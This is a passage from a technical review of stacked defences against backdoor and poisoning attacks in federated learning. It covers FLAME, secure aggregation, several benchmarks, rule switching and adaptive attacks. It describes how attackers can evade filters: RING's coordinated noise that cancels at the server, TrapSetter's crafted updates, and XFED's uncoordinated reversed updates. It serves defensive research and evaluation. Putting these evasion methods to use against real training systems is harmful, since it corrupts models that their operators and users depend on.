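The 1.41 is also more than the clipping bound of 1, which is the sensitivity that FLAME's noise formula assumes. FLAME adds noise only to remove backdoors, but a server that also wanted the noise to protect clients' data couldn't rely on the formula. Adaptive clipping causes a related problem, because when the server uses the median length of the updates as the bound, one client's data can change how much the server clips all the others. The server can estimate the median privately, which adds some noise, or use a fixed bound and lose the robustness guarantee that adaptive clipping preserves.

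DP-BREM avoids the difficulty by judging each client against something that is already private. The centre of its clipping, $\tilde m_{t-1}$, contains the previous round's noise, so it counts as public. Changing one record at client *i* then affects only that client's term in the sum, by at most

$$\min\left(2C, \; \frac{R}{b_i}\right)$$

where $b_i$ is the average size of the client's batches. Clipping two vectors never moves them further apart, so the limit from the client's own clipping survives the server's. With *C* = 1, *R* = 1 and batches of 50, one record can move the sum by 0.02. A filter could use the same idea by comparing each update with last round's noised aggregate and a fixed threshold. AlignIns comes halfway, since it measures angles to the global model, but it then compares each client's angle with the median of the others.

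### When clients don't trust the server

All of this assumes that clients will let the server see their updates before noise is added. If they won't, they have to add the noise themselves, and every server stage then works with noisy inputs.

*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how noise added by clients affects backdoor defences. Its first experiments used MNIST, with 30 clients per round, a fifth of them malicious, and a strict privacy setting of ε = 1. The server ran one of six defences, including FLAME and Multi-Krum. Malicious clients that skipped the noise produced stronger backdoors but were easier to detect. When they added noise as honest clients do, their backdoors were weaker, but the defences could no longer identify them.

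In the earlier calculation, noise hides an attacker by making the distances between updates nearly equal. Without noise, two honest clients send identical updates, which are a distance of 0 apart, and a malicious update at right angles to them is 1.41 away. After every client adds noise of length 10, those distances become about 14.14 and 14.21.

Li, Wang and colleagues then built an attack, RING, that keeps the benefit of the noise without its drawback. The malicious clients coordinate their noise so that it cancels when the server adds up the updates. For example, two clients could send *b* + *z* and *b* − *z*, where *b* is the backdoored update and *z* is a large random vector. Each looks like an update with ordinary privacy noise, but their average is exactly *b*. Across four image and text datasets with heterogeneous data, RING's average success rate against the six defences was 90.3%.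 The attackers didn't need to know which defence the server was using. The countermeasures the researchers tried all reduced accuracy or privacy.

These tests show that FLAME's results, which come from filtering before adding noise, don't carry over to a system where clients add noise first. They don't test the effect of order either, because none of them uses the same defences to filter clean updates on the server and adds the noise afterwards.

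Cryptography can keep the better order without trusting the server. In DP-BREM+, a version of DP-BREM for untrusted servers, each client clips its own momentum, and the clients and server jointly check that its length is within *C* without revealing the momentum. The clients also generate the noise together, so nobody knows or controls it, which prevents the cancelling trick. But the protocol checks only lengths, so filtering by angle as well would require comparing hidden updates with one another, as FLAME's much slower two-server version does.

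## Whether the stack holds when one stage fails

Designers stack defences partly so that a later stage can handle an earlier one's errors. How well this works depends on how the earlier stage fails. It can miss malicious updates, reject honest ones, use a badly set bound or be unable to run, and each failure leaves the next stage with different inputs.

### What a failed stage passes on

Suppose 20 clients send updates, eight of them malicious, and the server filters the updates before taking a median.

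| What the filter rejects | Honest clients left | Malicious clients left | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| 8 malicious | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 malicious | 12 | 6 | 33% |
| 2 malicious and 6 honest | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| 8 honest | 4 | 8 | 67% |

A filter that rejects no honest clients leaves the median no worse off than having no filter, even if it misses malicious ones. Rejecting honest clients is more dangerous. Suppose 8 of 20 clients are malicious, and the filter rejects two of them along with six honest clients. The malicious share rises from 40% to 50%, and the median loses the guarantee it would have had without the filter. A filter raises the malicious share whenever attackers make up a smaller share of the clients it rejects (25% here) than of all clients (40%). The malicious share rose in this way in FLAME's test with blended updates.

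The filter also affects the settings of the next stage. A server that expects eight malicious clients and uses a trimmed mean would normally drop the eight highest and eight lowest values of each parameter. If the filter leaves only 12 updates, the server can't drop 16 values, so it has to trim fewer and assume that the filter has already removed some attackers.

Nguyen and colleagues found that some earlier defences made an attack on CIFAR-10 more successful. The constrain-and-scale attack succeeded 81.9% of the time with no defence, but 100% of the time against Krum, FoolsGold and Auror, an older filter based on K-means. Auror caught none of the malicious clients, and accuracy fell from 89.8% to 26.1%. The researchers explain that such defences discarded many honest updates, which increased the attackers' share of the updates that remained.

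A bad filter can also lower the accuracy of a robust rule that works well without it. When Mai and colleagues trained on very uneven EMNIST data with 30% of clients malicious and no server training, the geometric median reached 81.5% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 69.1% with their angle-based filter and 67.1% with the loss-based filter, and results varied far more between runs. Yet the filter could not replace the robust rule. On CIFAR-10, also with 30% malicious clients, accuracy was only 11% to 12% when a plain average replaced the geometric median, with or without the filter.

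A badly set clipping bound changes how much each client can influence the model, but not how many clients remain. Malicious updates reach the next stage at full strength if the bound is too high, and the model barely learns from honest clients if it is too low. In FLAME, the error also affects the noise, which is proportional to the bound. With a bound ten times too high, malicious updates can be ten times longer and the noise is ten times stronger. On FLAME's CIFAR-10 network, that noise would form a vector about 16 times as long as a typical honest update, which would damage the model.

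A stage may also be unable to run. A server without clean data can't fine-tune, and one that receives encrypted updates can't compare them. The next stage then receives unprocessed inputs, although its settings may have been chosen for processed ones. In FLAME's network-traffic test, for example, removing the backdoor took ten times as much noise without the filter.

### Independent and shared failures

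Suppose a filter misses 20% of attacks and a later stage fails against 10%. If the failures are independent, 2% of attacks get past both (0.2 × 0.1). The figure rises to 10% if every attack that defeats the later stage also defeats the filter, and falls to zero if no attack defeats both. The combined rate can't be calculated from the separate rates alone, so it has to be measured by running the attacks against both stages together.

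Even 2% may be too optimistic, because it is a share of the attacks on some list, and a real attacker doesn't pick from the list at random. Multiplying failure rates makes sense for machines that break down by chance, but an adaptive attacker who finds one attack that defeats both stages can use it every time. The important question is therefore whether any such attack exists. Krum and fine-tuning each failed alone but held together, which shows that two stages can share few weaknesses to the attacks researchers tried. They may share more weaknesses to attacks designed to defeat both.

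Attackers need feedback to search for the overlap. They get some from the global model, which the server sends them every round, and they could learn more from knowing which clients the server rejected. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes a filter whose public records conceal which clients it rejected and how many. This makes it harder to find the filter's threshold by trial and error, though attackers can still test whether their backdoor works in the next global model.

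Stages tend to fail together when they rely on the same assumption. All three stages of FLAME depend on an honest majority, because the filter accepts the majority cluster, the clipping bound is the median length of the updates, and the noise is proportional to that bound.

### When malicious clients are the majority

Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME with 25% to 60% of clients malicious. When fewer than half were malicious, the filter admitted only honest clients and the backdoor never worked. When more than half were malicious, FLAME failed because most of the clients it admitted were malicious.

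The minimum cluster size makes this unavoidable. With 100 clients, the filter accepts only a cluster of at least 51. If 60 clients are malicious, any cluster it accepts contains at least 11 of them, because only 40 clients are honest. If the malicious updates are similar enough, the cluster may contain only attackers, in which case the server rejects every honest client. In the image experiments, the malicious updates differed enough for the filter to reject some of them, but malicious updates still dominated those it accepted.

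Clipping and noise can't be relied on to make up for this. Suppose the 40 honest updates have length 1 and the 60 malicious ones have length 50. The median length is then 50, so clipping to the median changes nothing. On the CIFAR-10 network, the noise vector would be about 80 times as long as an honest update. Attackers who wanted a working backdoor would send shorter updates to avoid so much noise, but those who only wanted to ruin the model would benefit from it.

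Random sampling can also produce a malicious majority in a single round. The table shows how this risk depends on the number of clients sampled when 20% of a large population is malicious.

| Clients drawn per round | Rounds with at least half malicious | Chance of such a round in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3% | 96% |
| 20 | 0.26% | 23% |
| 50 | 0.0002% | 0.02% |

Sampling more clients per round is itself a defence, because it protects every stage that depends on an honest majority. A stack tested with all clients taking part may fail when the server samples ten at a time.

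Nguyen and colleagues tested FLAME with random participation. They had 100 clients, 25 of them malicious, and drew between 60 and 90 in each round. The backdoor never worked. But this experiment couldn't produce a malicious majority, because even if a round of 60 had included all 25 attackers, they would have made up only 42% of it.

In their CIFAR-10 experiments, Mai and colleagues sampled 20 of 1,000 clients per round. With 30% of clients malicious, at least half of the sample would be malicious in about 5% of rounds, or roughly 70 of the 1,500. Accuracy still reached 66% with clipping after the geometric median. When the attack is untargeted, later honest rounds can evidently repair the damage from such rounds, though a backdoor might last longer.

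To avoid a shared failure, a designer can pair a stage that needs an honest majority with one that doesn't. FLTrust, for example, depends on the quality of the server's own data, which is unaffected by how many attackers the server samples.

### When the server can't see individual updates

Secure aggregation disables several stages at once because it gives the server only the sum of the updates. In the toy round with updates of 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −14, the server would receive −10 and couldn't distinguish this round from one in which all five clients had sent −2.

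*CQSA* (2026) notes that hiding individual updates from the server limits its ability to detect malicious behaviour. *DSFL* (2025) points out that Krum, the median and the trimmed mean need direct access to those updates, and *ByzSFL* (2025) adds that encryption complicates even checking their length. The server can still clip the merged update, add noise and fine-tune the model. It can also approximate a geometric median through repeated averaging, as Pillutla and colleagues showed. But it can no longer filter or clip individual clients' updates, even when no attacker is present.

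Cryptographers have restored some of these stages. *Armadillo* (Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo, 2025) restores a limit on update length while using only one server. Each client sends an encrypted update, and the server adds them together. A second, much smaller aggregation combines the clients' keys, which lets the server decrypt the sum but nothing else. Clients also send proofs that they followed the protocol and that their updates are within the length limit, so a malicious client can influence the sum only by choosing a harmful update within that limit.

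Armadillo needs three rounds of messages per aggregation, however many clients take part. The closest earlier system, ACORN-robust, needs 9 to 13 rounds for 1,000 clients. Each client does about 1.6 times as much computation in Armadillo as in ACORN-robust, but the server does less. Armadillo's experiments assume that at most 5% of clients are malicious and at most 5% drop out.

A length limit is only one stage, and the application sets it in advance, so it can't follow the median length of the current updates as FLAME's bound does. Five malicious clients out of 100 could still shift the average by up to 5% of the limit in a direction of their choice. In the handwriting experiment by Sun and colleagues, a shift of 3.3% of the clipping bound was enough to plant a backdoor.

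*PRoVeFL* (Kasyap, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) restores many more defences, including Krum, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, but needs at least two servers. Clients send encrypted updates multiplied by a secret random number. The servers calculate the quantities the rule needs, such as distances between updates, on the encrypted updates. They then jointly decrypt the results, which the random number still disguises. Multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the servers can find the smallest distances without knowing their true size. This avoids sorting encrypted values, which is very slow.

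If one random factor disguises all the distances, the servers can still work out the ratios between them, such as one distance being three times another. Kasyap and colleagues report that their system runs up to 100 times faster than Prio and ten times faster than ELSA, two earlier systems that divide trust among servers. Clients' updates stay private as long as at least one server is honest.

Whether this is acceptable depends on who runs the servers. Ma and colleagues argue that a company can rarely convincingly isolate its own servers from one another, and that using outside servers adds engineering work and risk. The same objection applies to *Efficient Byzantine-Robust Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Dimension Compression* (2025), whose privacy proof covers an attacker who controls one of its two servers but not both. FLAME's much slower encrypted version also relies on two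 independent servers.

Lesaignoux and colleagues explain why filtering protected data takes so much computation. An ordinary program can stop comparing two numbers at the first digit that differs, but when it stops reveals something about them. A program that must reveal nothing has to do the maximum work for every comparison, and sorting requires many comparisons. Their own system addresses a different problem, in which the server sees all the updates but must prove to outsiders that it filtered and averaged them correctly. To keep the proofs manageable, they replaced clustering with a simple test of the angle between each update and the average. The proofs still take minutes to produce and check, and they take up hundreds of megabytes.

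The need for privacy or proof therefore affects which stages a server can practically run. A stack that performed well when the server could see individual updates may need a simpler filter or none at all, and its designers would then have to test it again.

### How to test a stack for this

The direct test is to make each stage fail on purpose and measure how well the others still defend the model. The tester first runs the full stack against an attack optimised for it, then switches off each stage in turn, optimising the attack again for the stages that remain.

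Without the second optimisation, the results can be misleading. An attack designed to pass a filter might use small updates that do little damage. If the tester removes the filter but keeps the same attack, the model may still perform well, and the filter will look unnecessary. But a real attacker facing no filter would send more harmful updates.

Switching a filter off is also a milder test than defeating it. In the example with 20 clients, removing the filter leaves a malicious share of 40%, but a filter that makes enough mistakes can raise it to 50% or more. A second series of tests should therefore replace each stage with its worst case. FLAME's filter must accept at least 11 of 20 clients, so with eight attackers, at worst it accepts all eight and only three honest clients, a malicious share of 73%. For a clipping stage, the worst case is the highest bound the attacker can cause.

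A three-stage stack has seven set-ups to test: the full stack, three with one stage removed, and three with one stage in its worst case. Each needs its own attack. The tester should measure both main-task accuracy and attack success rate, and should also train without attackers to find out how much each stage lowers accuracy.

### What such tests have found

*FLAegis* (Mármol Campos, González-Vidal and colleagues, 2025) ran the removal part of this test on a defence with a filter and a robust rule. The filter first simplifies each client's model by dividing the range of parameter values into 45 bands and replacing each value with the symbol for its band. This step, called SAX, comes from time-series analysis and is meant to make suspicious differences stand out. The filter then compares the simplified models by angle and clusters them. If it finds more than one cluster, it divides the clients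 into two groups and rejects the smaller one.

The robust rule works on one parameter at a time. It uses a Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into frequencies, to estimate the point where the clients' values are most densely packed, and takes that point as the result. In the toy round this would be near 1.1, since three of the five values lie between 1.0 and 1.2.

The experiments used 50 clients and the handwritten characters of FEMNIST, on which plain averaging reached 84.5% with no attack. The filter had most trouble with the copying attack, in which all malicious clients send the same honest client's update. These are the accuracies under that attack, in per cent:

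| Malicious clients | Full defence | Without SAX | Average instead of robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.6 | 84.1 | 77.5 |
| 20% | 83.5 | 84.1 | 72.6 |
| 30% | 83.0 | 84.0 | 65.4 |
| 40% | 81.5 | 83.3 | 59.2 |

With 40% of clients malicious, the filter misjudged about nine of the 50 clients per round. The robust rule compensated for nearly all of these errors, a gain of 22 percentage points. This is good evidence that a second stage can keep a stack working when the first one fails.

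It isn't clear why averaging did so badly after the filter, since plain averaging held up well against the copying attack in the MNIST tests by Karimireddy and colleagues. The filter in FLAegis may have rejected honest clients, giving the copies more weight. The published detection figures don't show whether this happened, because they combine missed attackers with wrongly rejected honest clients.

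SAX caused the filter's mistakes in this case, since without it the filter classified every client correctly. But SAX helped against the min-max attack, which pushes malicious updates as far as possible without making them stand out. With 40% of clients malicious, accuracy under that attack was 82.5% with SAX and 77.5% without it. Testing only the copying attack would therefore have led an operator to remove a useful component.

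The robust rule slightly lowers accuracy when the filter works well. Under the other five attacks with 40% of clients malicious, where the filter made few or no mistakes, replacing the rule with an average raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.4 points. That loss seems worth accepting to protect against one of 22 points. Mármol Campos and colleagues also ran the robust rule without the filter. Under three of the attacks, including min-max, its accuracy fell to 78% as the number of attackers grew, while the full defence stayed around 83%.

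These tests don't include an adaptive attacker. The malicious clients didn't know which aggregation rule the server used, and the attacks stayed the same when the researchers removed a component. Attackers can exploit a rule that picks the densest value by all sending the same value. The copying attack does this with an honest client's values. A better-informed attacker could look for more harmful values that still pass the filter, and only an attack optimised against both stages would show whether any exist.

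The attacks may also have been too easy to show much benefit from stacking. Lesaignoux and colleagues, who include two of the designers of FLAegis, retested the two-stage defence on three datasets with 20 or 30 clients. Averaged over six attacks and several proportions of malicious clients, FLAegis lost 1.8 points of accuracy compared with averaging under no attack. Their simpler filter, followed by an average, lost 2.7 points. A coordinate-wise median alone, one of the oldest single-stage defences, lost 2.8 points, only one point more than FLAegis.

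Stages can also fail at different times. *Secure-CHG* (2026) combines filters with a score for how much each client contributes to the model. With only the filters and plain averaging, the backdoor's success rate became unstable late in training and ended at 33.06%. With only the contribution scores, the defence was weak at the start. According to the paper, early filtering stops attackers from building up trust, and the scores later expose those who have learned to look normal. A test could therefore miss the damage if it switched off the filters only after the scores had settled, or if it reported only the final round.

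Abacha and colleagues likewise measured what each of FedSurrogate's components contributed by adding them one at a time, without designing a new attack for each version. Fenaux and colleagues come closer to the full test by designing a separate attack for each filter or aggregation rule, but they didn't optimise those attacks again after adding fine-tuning.

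## What tests across many attacks show, and the case for switching rules

Much of the evidence for stacked defences comes from their own designers, who also chose the attacks, the data and the settings. Benchmarks run many defences against the same attacks under the same conditions, but different benchmarks can rank the same defence very differently. FLAME comes near the top of one recent benchmark and near the bottom of another.

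### Repeated and one-off backdoors

In the main experiment of *BackFed*, 100 clients train an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and ten of them are malicious. The server samples ten clients per round. The attack begins once the model has converged and lasts 300 rounds. Whenever the server picks a malicious client, that client poisons 20 of every 64 images it trains on.

Some of the backdoors use a fixed patch of pixels as the trigger, while others optimise the trigger. A3FL keeps adjusting its patch so that the current global model responds to it, and IBA trains a second network to generate triggers. The table gives attack success in per cent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. In the last column, the attackers act in only one round, using a fixed patch and scaled-up updates.

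| Defence | Fixed patch | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA | One-off, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 58.2 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100 | 99.4 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 59.5 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 100 | 49.8 |
| Geometric median | 81.0 | 54.0 | 99.4 | 100 | 23.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 57.3 | 100 | 100 | 0.8 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100 | 75.8 |
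| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 0.0 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100 | – |

IBA reached 100% against every defence except the robust learning rate, a rule that reverses the server's step for any parameter where too few clients agree on the direction. With no attack, that rule produced a model with 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for averaging, a loss few operators would accept.

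The 100% figures make the defences look worse than they were, though, because IBA's triggers already worked up to 60% of the time before any client had sent a poisoned update. An optimised trigger exploits weaknesses that even a clean image classifier has. No filter, clipping bound or aggregation rule can remove a weakness that honest training produces, so a fairer measure would be how much poisoning raises the attack's success rate.

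Krum did well against repeated attacks with a fixed patch, but the one-off attack succeeded against it 75.8% of the time. On handwritten characters, the same attack succeeded only 0.6% of the time. *BackFed* attributes Krum's failure to scaled malicious updates lying far from the honest ones but close to one another, which leads Krum to select them. If the server runs Krum within the limits of its guarantee, this can happen only when at least half of the clients in the round are malicious. With fewer attackers, a malicious update has a greater number of distant updates among its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours than an honest one has, so its score is worse. A malicious majority in that round, or a badly chosen *f*, is therefore a more likely cause than scaling alone.

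Norm clipping showed the opposite pattern, stopping the one-off attack completely but doing little against the repeated ones. This is a reason to combine it with Krum, but the benchmark tests its defences one at a time.

FLAME did worse than plain averaging against the fixed patch, the edge-case attack and A3FL. Its detection figures suggest that this was because it rejected too many honest clients. Rounds with any malicious clients had about 1.5 malicious clients on average. Under the fixed-patch attack, FLAME caught 11.5% of them, and only 4.1% of the clients it rejected were malicious. It must therefore have rejected about four clients per round, nearly all of them honest, which raised the malicious share from about 15% to about 23%. *BackFed* warns that FLAME's clustering is sensitive to its minimum cluster size, so a different setting might do better.

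The ranking of filters also changes with the data. DeepSight, which inspects clients' models and then clusters the clients, caught 10.4% of fixed-patch attackers on CIFAR-10 and 93.7% on handwritten characters. Multi-Krum's detection rate fell from 83.0% on CIFAR-10 to 26.3% on handwritten characters, even though the server knew how many malicious clients were in each round.

Some attacks also performed worse than their designers had reported. The distributed backdoor of Xie and colleagues succeeded 37.8% of the time against averaging, well below the ordinary fixed patch, because random sampling rarely selected its malicious clients for the same round. A3FL's published code allowed poisoned images to have pixel values outside the valid range, and the attack became significantly weaker once the team fixed this.

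### Backdoors without a server

In *BackDFL*, Bouchiha, Blanc and Han (2026) tested 13 defences in decentralised federated learning, which has no server. Each client trains its model, exchanges models with its neighbours and combines what it receives. The standard set-up has 20 clients with ten neighbours each. Three clients are malicious and poison a quarter of their data. Each honest client runs the defence itself, then takes the midpoint between its own model and the aggregate of its neighbours' models.

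The main comparison covers three attacks (Neurotoxin, A3FL and IBA) on CIFAR-10 and a traffic-sign dataset, with both similar and heterogeneous data. Bouchiha and colleagues report the attack success rate for the worst-affected honest client. They give FLAME the lowest mean, 0.341, just ahead of their own defence, ABALANCE, at 0.347. But the 12 results they print for FLAME average 0.362, which puts it just behind ABALANCE and about level with UBAR, a filter for decentralised learning, at 0.365.

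A trimmed mean, which has only one stage, averaged 0.427 on the same tests. FLAME's advantage over it is modest and disappears under the strongest attack. On CIFAR-10, IBA exceeded 0.677 against every defence, and against FLAME it reached 0.874 with similar data and 0.882 with heterogeneous data. On traffic signs with similar data, however, FLAME held IBA to 0.100. Adding stages didn't always help. Norm clipping averaged 0.505, and Weak-DP, the mild-noise defence from Sun's group, did worse at 0.569.

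These numbers don't apply directly to systems with a server. In one experiment, Bouchiha and colleagues tested the Neurotoxin attack with and without a server, using movement data from phones. With a server, Multi-Krum, FLAME and a similarity-based filter called SPP kept attack success between about 0.16 and 0.21. Without one, all three did worse, and the attack succeeded against SPP almost every time. In that setup, each client receives only its neighbours' models, and once its own model has absorbed some of the backdoor, malicious models no longer look unusual by comparison.

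Decentralisation also offers some protection, because an honest client keeps half of its own model each round, which dilutes whatever the attackers send. The attack also lasted only 30 rounds, a tenth as long as in *BackFed*. These differences may help explain why A3FL succeeded against FLAME on CIFAR-10 40% of the time here, with similar data, and 99.6% of the time in *BackFed*. The malicious share doesn't explain the gap, since an honest client had on average 1.6 malicious neighbours out of ten. IBA's success on CIFAR-10 is the finding most likely to generalise, because it appeared in both benchmarks.

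Ordinary training settings also affect how well a defence works. On traffic signs, A3FL's success against FLAME rose from 0.102 to 0.478 when clients made ten passes over their data per round instead of one. With five passes, it fell from 0.513 to 0.104 as the batch size rose from 16 to 64. Someone who tested FLAME with only one of these settings could conclude that it works well or that it barely works, depending on the setting.

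### Attackers who don't coordinate

Many strong attacks assume that malicious clients share information. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) presents an untargeted attack without that assumption. The malware on each device runs independently, has no information about the defence, and uses only that device's data and the global models it receives.

The malicious client trains honestly to get an update Δ, then pushes it backwards by a distance μ:

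$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \Delta - \mu \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

If Δ has length 1 and μ is 3, the client sends an update of length 2 in the opposite direction. Choosing μ is hard because the attacker can't see other clients' updates, so it uses changes in the global model, which it assumes roughly reflect how far honest updates spread. For each parameter, the attacker takes the median change over the last eight rounds and adds four times the typical deviation from that median. It uses the length of the resulting vector as μ.

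On MNIST, with 20 of 100 clients malicious and similar data on each, the model reached between 93% and 96% accuracy without an attack. The attack then cost it this many percentage points:

| Defence | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|
| Averaging | 81.4 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 |
| FreqFed | 80.9 |
| Clipped Clustering | 80.1 |
| FLAME | 79.2 |
| FoolsGold | 36.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 |
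| Coordinate-wise median | 12.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 |

SignGuard filters updates by their length and by how many of their values are positive or negative. FreqFed clusters them by their low-frequency components. Both then average the remaining updates.

Simple rules beat most of the elaborate designs here by a wide margin. Mouri and colleagues argue that filters remove only outliers, and their attack avoids producing them, so each malicious update gets through whole. A median or trimmed mean still discards some of the update's parameter values. This can't be the full explanation, because Multi-Krum also accepts or rejects whole updates and did as well as the median.

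FLAME's loss of 79 points is hard to reconcile with its design, which includes clipping. Even if its filter did as badly as possible and admitted 51 clients, including all 20 attackers, clipping would cut the malicious updates to about the length of the honest ones. With 31 honest clients pushing the model forwards and 20 attackers pushing it backwards, the model would still move in the right direction, at about a fifth of its normal speed. The loss therefore suggests that the tested version didn't clip. Mouri and colleagues describe FLAME as a filter that removes updates too far from the global model, and mention neither clipping nor noise.

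The experiment is therefore good evidence against filtering followed by a plain average, but weak evidence against the full stack. The paper recommends FLTrust for servers that can collect trusted data, and otherwise Multi-Krum, as long as fewer than 20% of clients are malicious. Even Multi-Krum lost 40 points on shopping data when 20% of clients were malicious and the server sampled 1% of 10,000 clients per round.

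### Choosing a rule in every round

If every rule has an attack that defeats it, a server could keep several rules and choose one each round. *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Yue, Jin and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for a server that doesn't know how many clients are malicious or what they are doing.

Their first design, Hybrid-R, needs a small reference dataset, with 100 examples in the experiments. In each round the server applies every rule $f_j$ to the same updates, which gives it one candidate model per rule. It keeps the candidate with the lowest loss $\mathcal{L}_0$ on the reference data:

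$$j^* = \arg\min_j \; \mathcal{L}_0\big(w_t + \eta \, f_j(\Delta_1, \dots, \Delta_n)\big)$$

In the toy round with updates of 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and −14, averaging gives a step of −2, a trimmed mean gives 0.93 and Krum gives 1.1. The server would try all three steps and probably reject −2, without having to identify the malicious client.

The second design, Hybrid-NR, needs no reference data. The server again applies every rule to the updates, then feeds the results into a final rule, FreqFed by default. This makes it a kind of stack. Yue and colleagues compare it to a series of filters and say that running Krum before SignGuard might give a different result from the reverse. In their formula, though, all the first-stage rules receive the original updates, so the order of those rules makes no difference and only the choice of final rule matters.

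The tests covered both designs, using 30 clients and heterogeneous data on three tasks, and measured how much each of six attacks reduced accuracy. Every existing defence tested failed in at least one case. Centred clipping, which judges updates by their distance from a running average, collapsed under an attack built to exploit that average. FreqFed resisted two attacks separately but failed when half of the attackers used one and half used the other.

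Averaged over the attacks, either hybrid lost well under ten percentage points of accuracy on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious. Yue and colleagues report that the hybrids avoided catastrophic failures under every attack, though they didn't always beat the best single rule. They plot these results but don't give a worst-case number. The hybrids' losses also stayed low when attackers changed tactics from round to round.

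Two of the six attacks plant backdoors, but the study measures damage as a change in test accuracy, so a backdoor that leaves accuracy unchanged would count as no damage. Hybrid-R can miss such a backdoor too, because it chooses the candidate with the lowest loss on clean data. If the backdoored candidate has a loss of 0.30 and the clean one 0.32, the server picks the backdoored one. This could easily happen, since Fenaux's group found that their malicious updates improved Krum's accuracy.

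With only a hundred examples, it is also hard to tell similar candidates apart. At 80% accuracy, the sampling error is about four percentage points, although testing all candidates on the same examples cancels some of it. The server reuses those examples every round, and Yue and colleagues suspect that overfitting to them explains why reference data sometimes didn't help.

### An attack on the switching server

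Yue and colleagues then designed their own attack, TrapSetter. It looks for a bad model close to where honest training is heading, so the malicious updates don't have to be large.

The attacker first trains on its own data to estimate the next honest global model. It then searches a grid of nearby models along two directions, one opposite to the honest update and one random. It tests each model on its own data and picks the least accurate one as the trap, then calculates the update that would make a plain average produce the trap. Suppose six honest clients each send an update of 1.0, and four attackers want the average to be 0.4. All ten updates must sum to 4, so the attackers need to contribute −2 in total, or −0.5 each. Each attacker also varies its search radius and scaling at random so that the attackers' updates don't cluster.

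When 30% to 50% of clients were malicious, TrapSetter reduced accuracy under Hybrid-R by 5 to 15 percentage points more than the other attacks, and perhaps slightly more under Hybrid-NR. It consistently beat the other attacks on Fashion-MNIST and movement data. A larger reference dataset made it less harmful.

An attacker could probably do more damage than TrapSetter does. TrapSetter is designed to attack a plain average and does not account for the list of rules or how the server chooses among them. An attacker that knew the list could run every rule itself, predict which candidate the server would choose and optimise its updates against that one.

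### Switching compared with stacking

A switching server fails if all its rules fail in the same round, or if it picks a bad candidate when a good one is available. A stack can fail in a different way, when an early stage spoils the input of a later one. When every rule receives the original updates, a filter that rejects honest clients can't remove the honest majority that the median needs.

Switching gives up the main benefit of stacking, though, because one stage can no longer remove what another leaves behind. When Fenaux's group tested Krum and fine-tuning, for example, they prevented a backdoor only when combined, so a server that switched between the two would have ended up with a backdoor whichever it used.

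In Mai and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests with 30% of clients malicious, their filter lowered accuracy, and a server that switches between defences could have avoided that by leaving the filter out. With 60% malicious, the filter and server training helped only when used together, so choosing between them would have gained almost nothing.

A server could also include whole stacks among its candidates. It could then use a filter only when the filter helps, and still combine stages when no single one is enough. Yue and colleagues don't test this. They avoided another combination, keeping only the clients that every filter accepts, because filters often disagree when data is heterogeneous and the server may be left with no clients. AlignIns runs some of the same risk because it requires each update to pass two checks.

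Switching takes more computation, but the times are short with 30 clients. On CIFAR-10, Krum took 0.30 seconds, Hybrid-R 1.33 and Hybrid-NR 1.57. The server can run the rules in parallel to save time. The extra computation would matter more under encryption, where even one filter is slow and the server would need several. Like FLTrust, Hybrid-R also needs clean, representative data, and a biased reference set would bias its choice of rule.

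### Easy data and weak attacks

Khan and colleagues surveyed the experiments in 50 papers on defences and found that many prove little. About 30% relied on MNIST, half gave all clients similar data, and 40% used only simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. Only 24% tested a large population of devices from which the server samples a few per round.

They then measured how much such choices matter, mostly by running a trimmed mean against attackers who made up 20% of clients:

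| What changed | Milder result | Harsher result |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | MNIST: loses under 1% | CIFAR-10: loses up to 50% |
| Training algorithm, MNIST | federated averaging: 98% falls to 96% | one gradient per round: 96% falls to 81% |
| How clients' data differs, Fashion-MNIST | grouped by class: 75% accuracy | Dirichlet split: 59% |
| Attack, Dirichlet split | fixed direction: 59% | optimised each round: 51% |

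(The two MNIST figures for federated averaging don't quite agree, but the loss is small in both.)

A defence tested only on MNIST can look robust mainly because the dataset is easy. This concern applies to several results that favour particular combinations, including many of those for mixing and adaptive clipping and the tests of FLTrust with parts removed. These results may still be correct, but they are weak evidence that the same would hold on harder data.

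The training algorithm can bias results the other way, making a defence look worse than it would in a real deployment. When each client sends only one gradient per round, training takes far longer, which gives attackers more time to do damage. Khan and colleagues needed 50 rounds of federated averaging on MNIST, where an earlier study had used 2,000 rounds of single gradients.

The third row of the table covers how researchers simulate heterogeneous data. One popular method sorts clients into groups and gives each group extra data from one class. Clients within a group still have similar data, so their updates are similar and a malicious one stands out. A Dirichlet split gives each client a random mixture of classes and a different amount of data, which is more like real records. Both methods count as heterogeneous, and Mouri and colleagues used the grouped method when they varied the data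 in their experiments.

Khan and colleagues also built an attack on FLDetector, a filter that predicts each client's next update from its past ones and removes clients whose updates stray from the prediction. The malicious clients make the same prediction and add a small harmful change to it. On a dataset of handwritten characters, FLDetector caught none of them.

Defences that depend on each client's history have a further problem with phones, because the server may pick a given phone only once or twice. FedSurrogate, for example, averages its scores over rounds, and would have few scores to average for such a phone.

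Only 4% of the surveyed papers report results for individual clients, so the rest could easily miss the harm a filter does to the honest clients it rejects.

### Whether the assumed attackers are realistic

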